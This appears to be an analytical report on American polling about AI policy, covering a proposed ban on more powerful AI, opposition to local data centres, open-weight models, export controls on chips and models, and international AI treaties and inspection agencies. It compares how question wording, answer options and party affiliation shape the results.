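Because the same people answered all the questions, simple subtraction shows how many changed their answer. No more than 21% can have chosen the ban both times. So at least

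$$63 - 21 = 42$$

per cent of the sample chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. That is two thirds of the ban's supporters in the pairing it won. The share is similar in both parties, at 47 of the 73 points among Democrats and 38 of the 56 among Republicans.

The ban is the first choice of at most about a fifth of likely voters. The others who backed it preferred it to having no rules at all. The AI Policy Institute interprets its own result similarly, as a rejection of the unregulated option more than a call for prohibition. A headline saying that 63% of voters want to ban more powerful AI would accurately report one question but misrepresent the survey as a whole.

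Republicans were less willing than Democrats to choose a ban over no regulation. Among Republicans, 24% preferred no regulation to the ban, but only 9% preferred it to mandatory standards. So at least 15% of Republicans preferred no regulation to the ban but not to standards, compared with at least 4% of Democrats. Since few people in either party wanted AI left unregulated, most of the 17-point gap seems to come from Republican dislike of the ban itself.

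When standards were an option, the gap shrank to 8 points, which is about the size of the margin of error after weighting. The education gap was larger. Only 13% of college graduates preferred the ban to standards, compared with 25% of people without a degree. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of each group chose the ban. Graduates were just as willing to restrict AI, but they had more faith in standards or were perhaps more reluctant to halt it outright.

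The 21% may understate support for a ban. The standards option described safeguards that would prevent AI from being used to make bioweapons and from escaping human control. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that in a much more powerful system, which is one of the main arguments for a pause. Respondents who took the description at face value were comparing a ban with safeguards that already worked. If they had been told that the safeguards might fail, more might have chosen the ban.

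The ban's description also omitted lost medical advances, lost jobs and what would happen if China kept building, which probably increased support for it. A ban that applied only to American companies could lose some of that support, given how many people told CBS News that the United States must develop AI faster than China. AIPI's June 2024 poll included a proposal that took other countries into account. TIME reports that 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China.

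In the June 2026 survey, AIPI also asked whether people agreed that companies should hold off on building smarter-than-human AI until they can show it is under their control. Support was 82%, with almost no difference between the parties. At least 61% of respondents (82 minus 21) agreed with this statement but did not choose the ban over standards.

Those answers may be consistent. Systems could become more powerful than today's without becoming smarter than humans, and a respondent might expect mandatory standards to provide the proof of control. The statement also set a condition for companies without proposing a law. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to draw agreement, especially when the statement sounds sensible and comes with no counterargument. The 82% is good evidence that both parties accept the principle of control before capability, but much weaker evidence that they support a legal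 prohibition.

### The restriction already in force

A ban on powerful AI is still hypothetical, but states and localities are already restricting data centres, the large buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models and for other computing. A moratorium on data centres temporarily stops new permits or construction. By August 2026, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres and protesters had rallied in dozens of states, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects.

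Annenberg has the best evidence on how quickly opinion moved, because it surveyed mostly the same people twice. The share who opposed building new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, opposition rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9 to 16), so a change in who took the survey can't explain the rise. Strong opposition grew from 31% to 44%, while the share who somewhat opposed it hardly changed.

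Opposition increased in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, which describes a 2026 poll by Public First for Politico, says that hostility has grown faster among Democrats. Annenberg's figures instead show a slightly larger rise among Republicans, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

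Before 2026, people had much weaker opinions on data centres, or none. An earlier Navigator Research poll found 36% in favour of a local data centre, 32% opposed and 32% unsure. *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), by the polling firm Change Research, reports that voters' support for building data centres across the country fell from 65% in March 2025 to 45% that December and about 36% in April 2026. Opposition rose from 14% to 42% and then 53% over the same period. Opinions on public policy rarely change this much in thirteen months, and these may change again if the costs or benefits of data centres do.

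Some of the apparent disagreement between polls comes from their answer options. In early March, while Annenberg was finding 49% opposition, Gallup found that 7 in 10 adults opposed an AI data centre in their area and 27% favoured one, as The Washington Times (2026) reports. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and 30% did. Gallup's two figures leave almost nobody in the middle. Without the neutral group, Annenberg's result becomes

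$$\frac{49}{49+21} = 0.70$$

which matches Gallup. The same calculation for Annenberg's summer survey gives 81%. In August, a poll by Embold Research for the data company Heatmap Pro put opposition at 75%, including 61% who were strongly opposed, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

### Party differences over data centres

Democrats are more opposed to data centres than Republicans in every poll here that splits the answer by party or past vote.

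| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area, spring (Annenberg) | 57% | 39% | +18 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area, summer (Annenberg) | 69% | 54% | +15 |
| Ban local data centres, or allow them with no AI rules (AIPI) | 63% | 49% | +14 |
| Ban local data centres, or allow them with AI rules (AIPI) | 44% | 29% | +15 |
| Oppose a data centre within three miles, by 2024 vote (Politico) | 53% | 33% | +20 |
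| Oppose more AI data centres, Georgia only (Atlanta Journal-Constitution) | 79% | 47% | +32 |

The partisan gap was larger in Georgia than in the national polls. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) commissioned a telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters there between 7 and 15 October, and 61% opposed building more data centres for AI. The gap may be larger because the question was about more data centres in general, while the national questions were about ones nearby. Some Republicans may want Georgia to have data centres, but not near their own homes. An approaching election may also have widened the gap.

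Few Republicans want new data centres nearby, despite the consistent partisan gap. In the summer, 19% told Annenberg that they supported new ones in their area. The Economist and YouGov found that 60% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Draeger (2026), in *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, notes that no age, racial or ideological group in that poll supported having one locally. Opposition also led support in state polls, by 51% to 30% in conservative South Dakota and by 47% to 24% in liberal California, according to Pluribus News.

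Opposing a local data centre is a weaker position than wanting a national moratorium. People routinely object to nearby construction they accept elsewhere, and one Georgia Republican described data centres to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution as "necessary evils". But opposition now extends beyond people's own neighbourhoods. In Change Research's poll, 53% opposed building data centres anywhere in the country, and Draeger reports that a plurality of Americans want the United States to stop building them.

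AIPI's figures call for caution because their age patterns conflict with those in other surveys. In Annenberg's summer survey, 70% of adults under 30 opposed local data centres, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over. AIPI found more opposition among older people, with 49% of those under 35 preferring a ban to data centres with no AI rules, compared with 65% of those aged 65 and over. AIPI's young respondents were also the least worried about AI in general, whereas Fox News and AP-NORC both found the youngest adults more cautious or concerned than the oldest. Annenberg, Fox News and AP-NORC recruited people at random, while AIPI used opt-in panels. Different questions could explain some of the conflict, but AIPI's age differences, including the large one on the bill requiring safety tests, need confirmation from a random sample.

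### AI, or electricity and water?

Opponents of data centres mostly give local and environmental reasons. Those in Georgia named environmental impact, nearby residents' quality of life, and water and electricity use as their top concerns, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% of respondents worried about the effect of AI data centres on electricity costs, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. Gallup found much more opposition to a local AI data centre than to a local nuclear power plant, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026).

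Annenberg's data support the reasons people gave pollsters, though such reasons can be rationalisations. Opposition rose 12 points without any clear change in opinion about AI, which should have worsened if dislike of AI had been driving the rise. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share saying the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%, both within the margin of error.

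Only 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Yet heavy users were nearly as likely as non-users to oppose local data centres (60% versus 64%).

The 15-point party gap on local data centres is also closer in size to the gaps in expectations about the environment and household bills than to the gap in general opinion of AI. Democrats were only 5 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI's overall effect on the country to be negative, but 21 points more likely to expect harm to the environment and, in the spring survey, 14 points more likely to expect a bad effect on utility costs. These are group averages, so they can't prove that environmental worries cause individual Democrats to oppose data centres.

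Change Research tested the role of AI more directly in April 2026 with two versions of a question about building data centres nationally. Opposition was 55% when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it described data centres only as facilities that store information and process data. This small difference may understate how much AI matters, because many voters had probably heard so much about AI data centres by then that they thought of AI anyway.

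AIPI's paired questions suggest that concern about AI does affect whether a sizeable minority support data centre bans. Respondents preferred a ban on new data centres in their community to allowing them with no AI rules by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was allowing them with AI rules, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow them. The rules covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for displaced workers, but not electricity bills or water. At least 19% of respondents therefore stopped choosing the ban when AI rules were offered, though some may have become unsure rather than chosen to allow data centres.

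Support for the data-centre ban fell much less than support for the ban on more powerful AI when respondents could choose AI rules instead. At least a third of the data-centre ban's supporters abandoned it, compared with at least two thirds for the AI ban. The 38% who still wanted to keep data centres out may have been worried about electricity, water, land or noise, or they may have objected to AI whatever the rules. AIPI didn't include the option of a data centre that paid for its own power, which would have helped to separate these groups.

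The offer of AI rules reduced support for the local ban on data centres by 19 points among Democrats and 20 among Republicans. Democrats were then evenly divided, with 44% for the ban and 44% for regulated data centres, while Republicans preferred regulated data centres by 54% to 29%.

The AI Policy Institute says that majorities of both parties, 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans, accept a local data centre if it comes with guardrails. But both answer options in that question allowed the data centre to be built. When respondents could refuse it, only Republicans still had a majority in favour.

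## Open-weight models and export controls

Rules on open release and exports both determine who can obtain a powerful AI model or the chips to run it. A developer that publishes a model's weights, or trained parameters, lets anyone download, alter and run the model on their own machines. The developer can't recall the files afterwards. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the advantages of open release as outside oversight, faster progress and less concentrated control over AI, but also warns of a growing potential for misuse.

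Export controls restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. For AI, they can cover models, advanced chips, the machines that make chips, and foreign companies' use of American cloud computing. In the debates over both export controls and open-weight models, supporters of restrictions mainly cite national security, while opponents mainly cite innovation and economic freedom. The two policies also overlap, because anyone in China can download an open-weight model. A ban on exporting powerful models would therefore achieve little unless it also limited open release.

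### Polls on open release

Polling on open release is limited. AIPI sponsored all four polls described here, which date from 2023 and 2024.

In the first poll, which YouGov conducted in September 2023, 47% of 1,118 voters opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* explains that the institute left the word "weights" out of the question because it expected most people not to know the term.

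The following May, the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* asked 1,053 people a longer version. (The document gives the day but not the year. It refers to chip controls that the Biden administration introduced "last year", which points to 2024.) The survey described open-source models as ones "where the code is public", so that anyone can use and alter them. Respondents then read that supporters think openness "democratizes AI" and spreads its power and benefits beyond a handful of entities, while opponents fear that bad actors could use the models to build biological weapons or spread propaganda, and think that powerful models must be controlled. When asked "Should we open source powerful AI models?", 15% said yes, 56% said no and 29% didn't know.

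Republicans were much more hostile than Democrats, with 74% saying no and 5% saying yes, compared with 48% and 25% of Democrats. If each party made up about a third of the sample, the margin of error on the 26-point difference in "no" answers is about 11 points after weighting, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the Republicans in this survey were unusually gloomy about AI. Among them, 76% agreed that it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly, compared with 43% of Democrats, and they were far more likely to feel afraid of AI, whereas most polls in the earlier sections found Democrats more worried. The 26-point difference may therefore have more to do with which Republicans answered than with open source.

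AIPI polled on the subject again in June 2024. TIME reported that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI but published neither the question nor a percentage, so the result adds little.

JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, had presented open-source AI as a way to protect free speech and remedy political bias in AI models. In July 2024 AIPI tested this argument by asking nearly 1,000 respondents to choose between tighter security for AI models, to guard against China, and looser security that might leave more room for free speech. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reports that respondents preferred tighter security by 43 points, with only modest differences between the parties.

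Robertson concludes that few people share the free-speech case for open source. The poll is weak evidence for this because respondents could choose free speech only by accepting less security, and many advocates of open models deny that this trade-off is necessary. Better evidence is the separate finding that only 31% of Trump voters agreed with Vance that open source would address political bias, even though he was on their party's ticket.

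The companies, researchers and advocacy groups that submitted written comments on open models took a very different view from the public polled by AIPI. Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support* reviewed these comments and found that only a minority wanted to ban or severely restrict open models. Almost all the organisations in that minority were non-profits focused on AI safety. The two results can both be right, because people who submit comments tend to have a stake in the outcome and most of the public has none. But AIPI is itself a non-profit that favours caution, and this report has no poll on the topic from a rival sponsor to compare with AIPI's.

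The four polls also predate DeepSeek's rise. In January 2025 the Chinese company released an open-weight model, and its chat program became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Google stores, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. A question about open source and China, which in 2024 was about Americans giving their technology away, could now equally be about Americans running Chinese models, and a restriction on American developers might seem to help DeepSeek. The 2023 and 2024 results can't show how people weigh that.

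### Whether people have a view on open weights

In the May 2024 survey, 29% of respondents and 37% of independents said they didn't know whether powerful models should be open source. Respondents were about as unsure on other technical questions. For example, 30% didn't know whether to cut off Chinese companies from American cloud computing. The high "don't know" rate on open source is therefore not evidence that people find it harder to judge than other parts of AI policy.

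Some of the 71% who answered may have had no opinion until they read the two arguments. Each side got one argument, but biological weapons are easier to picture than the democratisation of a technology. AIPI left out some practical benefits of open models, such as letting outside researchers look for flaws or letting small firms build on a model they could not afford to train. The definition was also loose, because "public code" describes ordinary open-source software, while the dispute in AI is mostly about model weights.

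Some respondents seem not to have connected the two policies. In the preceding question, 64% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries, but only 56% then rejected open-sourcing such models. So at least 8% of the sample, and at least 12% of Democrats, supported the export ban without opposing the publication of powerful models to the whole world. Respondents had just read critics' warning that export controls would be hard to enforce without threatening open-source AI.

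Familiarity with the main open models is also limited. In a June 2026 Verasight survey, 90% of adults said they had heard of ChatGPT, compared with 67% for "Meta AI / Llama" and 31% for DeepSeek. Meta AI is also the assistant inside Facebook and WhatsApp, so the 67% figure doesn't show how many knew of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models.

AIPI's question also didn't propose a law. A respondent who thinks "we" shouldn't open-source powerful models may only want companies to choose not to release them. The 56% is evidence of unease about open release, but not of support for criminalizing publication or requiring permission.

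### Exports of models and chips

Pollsters have asked about exports more often, and the national results have barely changed. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked about a ban on exporting powerful AI models in May 2024, June 2024 and January 2025, and 63% to 64% of respondents supported it each time. The May 2024 question had the same wording as the January 2025 question, which appears in *AIPI Toplines* (2025). Both included the arguments that Chinese access to American models is dangerous and that controls threaten innovation and favour large companies over small ones.

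In its survey of 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked about controls on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, again with an argument on each side. A week later it polled 1,023 likely voters on three bills before Congress, using wording given in its *Export Control Toplines* (2026). The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced chips to add checks and report signs of diversion to banned countries or users. The MATCH Act would require companies in allied countries to follow the same rules as American companies when selling chipmaking equipment to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would strengthen congressional oversight of exports of advanced chips and technologies to "countries of concern".

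| Question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Support or oppose** | | | | |
| Ban exports of powerful models (May 2024) | 64% | 60% | 76% | −16 |
| Ban exports of powerful models (June 2024) | 63% | 59% | 73% | −14 |
| Ban exports of powerful models (January 2025) | 63% | 62% | 66% | −4 |
| Control AI software and hardware (June 2026) | 64% | 61% | 72% | −11 |
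| Chip Security Act (June 2026) | 60% | 57% | 68% | −11 |
| MATCH Act (June 2026) | 63% | 59% | 77% | −18 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (June 2026) | 66% | 63% | 72% | −9 |
| **Forced choices** | | | | |
| Restrict China, or subsidise and deregulate at home (January 2025) | 45% | 47% | 45% | +2 |
| Keep AI from enemies, or free developers to innovate (10–11 June 2026) | 71% | 77% | 74% | +3 |
| Keep AI from enemies, or help companies innovate faster (18 June 2026) | 67% | 66% | 69% | −3 |
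| Restrict chip sales, or help companies sell more (18 June 2026) | 64% | 64% | 66% | −2 |

Republicans gave more support than Democrats to all seven single proposals. No other kind of measure covered so far shows such a consistent Republican lead. The margin of error on each gap in the June 2026 polls is about 9 points after weighting. The 18-point gap on the MATCH Act is well above that, and the other gaps are close to it. The gap was smaller in January 2025, but a 12-point change between two polls of this size could be due to chance.

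AIPI gave no argument against any of the three bills, though it had included one in its question the week before. Between 21% and 24% of respondents were unsure about each bill. Few people can have known the bills beforehand, so their answers are mostly reactions to a one-sentence description of a security measure. One of the bills also had "security" in its name.

### How firmly Republicans are the stricter party

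The Republican lead disappears in the four forced choices, where the gap averages zero, compared with −12 points on the seven single proposals. The same shift appeared in AIPI's questions on pre-release review, probably also because the alternative makes the question partly about regulating business. The parties hardly differ on the principle that security should come before sales.

Support for export controls also differs less by vote than by party identification. In the survey of 10 and 11 June 2026, 66% of Trump voters and 64% of Harris voters supported the controls, a gap of 2 points, compared with 11 points by party. People who identify as Republicans are stricter on exports, but Trump voters as a whole are not clearly stricter than Harris voters.

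Support for restrictions also depends on the alternative offered. In the forced choice from January 2025, respondents picked between two ways to keep the United States ahead of China: restricting China with export controls and security requirements, or subsidising American developers and limiting regulation. They preferred restriction by 45% to 25%, with 30% unsure. In the same survey, 63% wanted to ban the export of powerful models, so many supporters of a ban didn't choose restriction when the alternative was helping American companies.

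AI measures with a national security purpose don't always get more support from Republicans than from Democrats. The parties have stayed close on rules that would make AI companies protect their models from theft by foreign governments or other hostile actors. In early June 2024, 84% of each party backed a law requiring state-of-the-art security, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*. Mandatory cybersecurity standards had a party gap of +2 in January 2025, and a similar proposal had a gap of −6 in June 2026.

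Attitudes to China may explain why exports are different. American Compass, a conservative think tank that favours a harder line on trade with China, found that nearly 60% of Americans wanted to prevent Chinese investment in the United States, while 58% of Democrats wanted to encourage it. Winning the AI race was important to 54% of Americans but only 39% of Democrats. The exception was exporting advanced AI chips to China, which was widely opposed. Of the three chip bills, the MATCH Act had the widest partisan gap and was the only one whose description named China. That fits this explanation, although the bill also puts pressure on allies, which may appeal more to Republicans.

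Most Republicans still supported export controls after a Republican president loosened them. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its powerful H200 chip to China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*. Six months later, an AIPI poll found that 72% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats supported the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress more say over such sales. Democrats would be expected to show more support than Republicans if respondents were following the president's lead or judging the bill as a check on him. But AIPI mentioned neither Trump nor the H200, and many respondents may not have known of the decision, so a question that named him could produce a different gap.

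Supporters of export controls may also disagree about what the controls would achieve. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults which country was more advanced in developing AI. Of those surveyed, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. People who think China is already ahead may want export controls to slow it down, or may doubt that withholding American technology can still make much difference. The export polls measured whether people supported the policy, but not what they expected it to do.

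## International agencies and treaties

The United States can impose export controls by itself, but treaties, shared standards and international agencies need other governments to agree and usually bind the United States as well. Supporters argue that dangerous AI can do harm far from the company that built it, and that companies could avoid one country's rules by moving to another. Opponents worry that foreign governments would gain influence over American companies while China carried on without restrictions.

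Four polls from the first half of 2026 found Republican support for international rules ranging from about 40% to 78%. A change in opinion is unlikely to explain the gap, because the polls that found 77% and about 40% were a week apart. The questions differed in whether they offered an alternative, who would negotiate, what part China would play and what respondents read before answering.

### Four questions from 2026

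In February, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 2,509 adults whether the United States should work with other nations to "create an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs". The published description doesn't specify the treaty's rules, which countries would be involved or how it would be enforced.

In mid-May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should "coordinate AI regulations with other countries" or "act independently". Interviewers pressed anyone who answered "both" to pick one. Voters favoured coordination by 51% to 49%, with almost nobody undecided.

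A week earlier, in its poll for ARI, Morning Consult had asked 750 Republican voters about an agreement with China. It first told them that Trump could negotiate with China in person and make it accept American rules for AI, and that these rules would stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from ever controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure that America, not China, set the global standard. It then asked whether they would support Trump negotiating such an agreement. 47% said they would strongly support it and 30% somewhat.

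The fourth question comes from the AI Policy Institute's June survey, whose full wording is in *AI Toplines* (2026). The proposal was for the United States to work with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, similar to agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety. Respondents read that supporters think AI risks cross borders and that coordinating with allies would stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. They also read that opponents think agreements could constrain American AI, give foreign governments influence over American companies and slow progress while China continues without restrictions.

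| Poll | Proposal | Alternative or counterargument | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | Treaty to regulate large-scale AI | None in the published wording | 82% | 78% | +4 |
| ARI | Trump negotiates American rules with China | None | not asked | 77% | none |
| AI Policy Institute | Shared safety standards with other countries | Opponents' argument | 55% | 49% | +6 |
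| Fox News | Coordinate AI regulations with other countries | Act independently | about 60% | about 40% | about +20 |

"Not sure" options explained much of the disagreement between polls on safety testing, but they don't explain this one. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 33% of Republicans opposed shared standards and 18% were unsure. In ARI's, 9% opposed the agreement and 14% were unsure. Support among Republicans who had an opinion was therefore

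$$\frac{49}{49+33} = 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{77}{77+9} = 0.90$$

Fox News had almost no undecided respondents, so its figure stays at about 40%. Removing the undecided widens the range to about 50 points.

Only the Fox News poll shows a party gap clearly larger than its margin of error. With roughly 400 voters in each party, that margin is about 7 points before accounting for weighting. The AI Policy Institute's 6-point gap is within the margin of about 10 points calculated earlier, and the Maryland survey's 4-point gap is about equal to its margin.

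Independents don't fit a consistent pattern either. They were the most supportive group in the AI Policy Institute's survey, with 60% in favour and 16% opposed, but they split evenly in the Fox News poll. In Maryland's survey they must have been less supportive than either party, because the national figure of 77% is lower than both parties' figures.

### Coordination or independence

The Fox News question measures which of two approaches people prefer. Someone can favour a treaty and still, when made to choose, prefer that the United States write its own rules. If 78% of Republicans favour a treaty and about 60% would rather act independently, then at least

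$$78 + 60 - 100 = 38$$

per cent of Republicans hold both views. The two polls sampled different populations in different ways, so 38% is only a rough figure, but it shows that the results needn't contradict each other.

Voters in the Fox News sample divided by party when asked to choose between working with foreign governments and acting independently. They were not unusually divided over AI in general, as the parties differed by only 6 points on whether regulation should put the public interest ahead of innovation (Fox News, 2026). Age also made little difference to support for coordinating with foreign governments, which 49% of voters under 30 and 54% of those aged 65 and over preferred.

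Forced choices between regulation and business freedom had a similar effect in the AI Policy Institute's questions on safety testing. In the Fox News poll, the alternative raised another old dispute, over how far the United States should tie itself to other countries. The preceding questions may have added to the effect by making national rules seem normal, because voters had just said how much responsibility the tech industry, the federal government and the states should have for regulating AI.

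A general Republican wish to withdraw from the world is an unlikely explanation. In a June survey by the Reagan Institute (2026), 71% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats wanted the United States to be more engaged abroad and take the lead, as did 76% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. But a country can lead by acting independently or by persuading others to adopt its rules, so Republicans who want American leadership may still dislike rules that other governments help to write.

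### The cost of involving other countries

Comparing questions within one survey avoids differences between samples. The AI Policy Institute asked the same people about international standards and about three domestic proposals on safety tests and reviews. All four were support-or-oppose questions with an argument on each side and a "not sure" option.

| Support in the June 2026 survey | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
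|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic testing and review (average of three questions) | 64% | 68% | 63% |
| Shared standards with other countries | 55% | 49% | 60% |
| Difference | −9 | −19 | −3 |

Republican support was 19 points lower for the international proposal than for the domestic ones, too large a drop to put down to chance. Thirty-three percent of Republicans opposed shared standards, nearly double the share who opposed any other proposal in the survey. Democratic support was also lower for the international proposal, and the difference between the two parties' drops is small enough that it could be noise.

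The domestic questions also included an opposing argument, so the presence of one can't alone explain the drop, but its content may have mattered. Critics of domestic testing warned about slower innovation and government control, while critics of shared standards also raised foreign influence and an unrestrained China. Republicans may have responded to those two additional objections, or they may simply dislike international standards. Half the sample would have had to see the proposal without arguments to separate the two explanations.

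The AI Policy Institute plays down this result in its report on the survey. One chart is headed "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%", but it covers eight selected measures and leaves out shared standards, which 49% of Republicans supported. Another chart includes shared standards but labels them "Coordinate with allies on standards". The question asked about "other countries", and only the supporters' argument mentioned allies. Some respondents may have been thinking of China or Russia, and a question limited to allies might have drawn more support.

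### Trump's name and China's role

ARI's question combined a Republican president, a named rival and terms that favoured the United States. Any of these could have raised Republican support, and ARI didn't ask a version without them.

Another question in the same poll helps estimate the effect of Trump's name. Earlier in the questionnaire, ARI told respondents that Trump was considering a plan to let the federal government test advanced AI systems for national security risks before release. Among Republicans, 76% supported the plan, almost the same share as supported the China agreement. The AI Policy Institute also asked about government testing for national security risks, but without naming Trump. The table compares the two pollsters' results among Republicans who had an opinion.

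| Support among Republicans with an opinion | Government testing | International rules |
|---|---|---|
| ARI: names Trump, gives no opposing argument | 86% | 90% |
| AI Policy Institute: names no politician, gives an argument on each side | 78% | 60% |
| Difference | 8 | 30 |

ARI's figure for testing is 8 points higher. That difference should include the effect of Trump's name, the lack of an opposing argument and any difference between the two samples. If these add the same amount to support for international rules, they explain 8 points of the 30-point gap on that question, and the other 22 come from something specific to the international questions. Sampling error on this comparison is roughly 11 points, so it probably doesn't explain all of the remaining 22, though the size of the remainder is uncertain.

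The assumption that Trump's name affects answers to both questions equally may be wrong. A president negotiates with foreign leaders personally, so his name could matter more in a question about a deal with China than in one about a testing programme. Trust in Trump to bargain well would then explain more of the difference. Only an experiment that named a different negotiator to each randomly assigned group could measure this. ARI also interviewed only Republicans, and Democrats might have reacted to Trump's name in the opposite way.

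Both questions mentioned China, so the mention alone can't explain the difference. In ARI's question, China accepts American rules, while in the AI Policy Institute's question, opponents argue that China ignores everyone's rules. Republican support was high in the first case and low in the second, as one would expect if Republicans judge an agreement by whether it would restrain China.

Under ARI's terms, the United States also had no obligations. An actual deal would probably limit American companies, or at least include some concession in return for China's agreement. Many voters may doubt that Trump could dictate terms. When Fox News asked about his recent summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, 52% of all voters thought Xi had got more of what he wanted and 46% thought Trump had. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center, only 17% of Republicans thought the United States was ahead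 of China in developing AI, while 30% thought China was ahead. The 77% shows that Republicans don't object to a deal with China as such, but not how much they would give up to get one.

### An agency with inspectors

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked about a much more specific agreement in its February 2024 survey. The program describes the proposed body as modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and OpenAI had both proposed an AI agency of this kind.

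Respondents first read in a briefing that some experts feared highly autonomous AI could escape human control and cause massive harm, and that others considered such fears unrealistic and unsupported by evidence. They also read that more than half of the AI experts in a survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction.

The proposed treaty had two parts, according to the Program for Public Consultation's full account of the questionnaire. First, member countries would agree that large-scale AI programs must always allow human operators to shut them down, have strong protection against hacking and misuse, and not cause major unintended harm. Second, an international agency would monitor and inspect each country's projects and help fix any problems. Members would have to disclose information about their programs and accept inspections, and non-members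 would come under pressure to do the same.

After reading arguments on both sides, 77% of voters wanted the United States to work towards such a treaty, including 84% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans. Support ranged from 70% in the most Republican congressional districts to 79% in the most Democratic ones, a smaller gap than between the parties.

Majorities in both parties found the cases for and against the treaty convincing, though the case for it convinced many more people. The objections to the survey's proposals that convinced majorities included the claims that regulation would stifle innovation and that international agencies might abuse their power. Many people who supported the agency must have seen merit in an argument against it. A campaign against the agency that focused on abuse of power could appeal to a concern that much of the public already shares.

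Republicans were no more wary of an international agency than of a federal one. In the same 2024 survey, 68% of them backed a new federal AI agency and 71% backed the international one. In 2026, Republican support was 79% for the federal agency and 78% for the treaty. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, by contrast, the international proposal did much worse than the domestic ones.

Both pollsters presented objections, at least in Maryland's 2024 survey, so their presence doesn't explain the contrast, but the design of the treaty might. Maryland's version included inspections and pressure on countries that refused to join, which partly addresses the worry that rivals would keep building dangerous systems. The AI Policy Institute's version had no means of enforcement, and respondents read the objection about China immediately before they answered. Maryland's two agencies also had different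 jobs, with the federal one overseeing AI in general and the international one dealing with systems that might cause a catastrophe.

### What the briefing contributed

High Republican support for the treaty doesn't seem to depend on reading a long explanation first. Respondents to Maryland's 2024 survey read a briefing about AI escaping human control, which could have produced some of their support. Respondents in 2026 probably had no briefing, but national support was again 77%. Republican support rose from 71% to 78%, while Democratic support fell from 84% to 82%.

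The two surveys can't isolate the effect of the briefing because the president, the sampled population and the description of the treaty also changed between them. The short 2026 description left out the agency and its inspectors, which may have made the treaty more attractive to Republicans and offset the effect of removing the briefing. The party gap narrowed from +13 to +4, much as it did on Maryland's questions about tests and a federal agency, so the cause is probably not specific to treaties.

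The 78% may reflect Republicans' general approval of agreements on dangerous technology rather than a considered view of AI, because they supported treaties on nuclear weapons about as much as a treaty on AI. In the same national survey of February 2026, Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found that 81% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats favoured nuclear arms treaties with Russia that limit both countries' weapons and require extensive inspections. It also found that 77% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favoured continuing to observe the international moratorium on nuclear tests.

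Respondents' support varied between international measures. Only 58% of Republicans favoured continued military aid to Ukraine, compared with 75% of Democrats. However, Maryland chose its 2026 questions from proposals that had already won support in both parties, so the survey is poorly suited to finding partisan disagreement.

Majorities of both parties also supported the treaty in all 39 competitive states and districts that Maryland surveyed. Support ranged from 63% to 85% among Republicans and from 70% to 89% among Democrats. Some of that variation is due to chance, because the local samples were small.

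### Autonomous weapons

Maryland has asked three times about a treaty to ban weapons that use AI to fire on targets without a human decision. Support was 85% among Democrats and 77% among Republicans in 2024, 77% and 75% in 2025, and 82% and 81% in 2026. In the first two surveys, a UN agency would have enforced the ban, but the published 2026 wording doesn't mention one.

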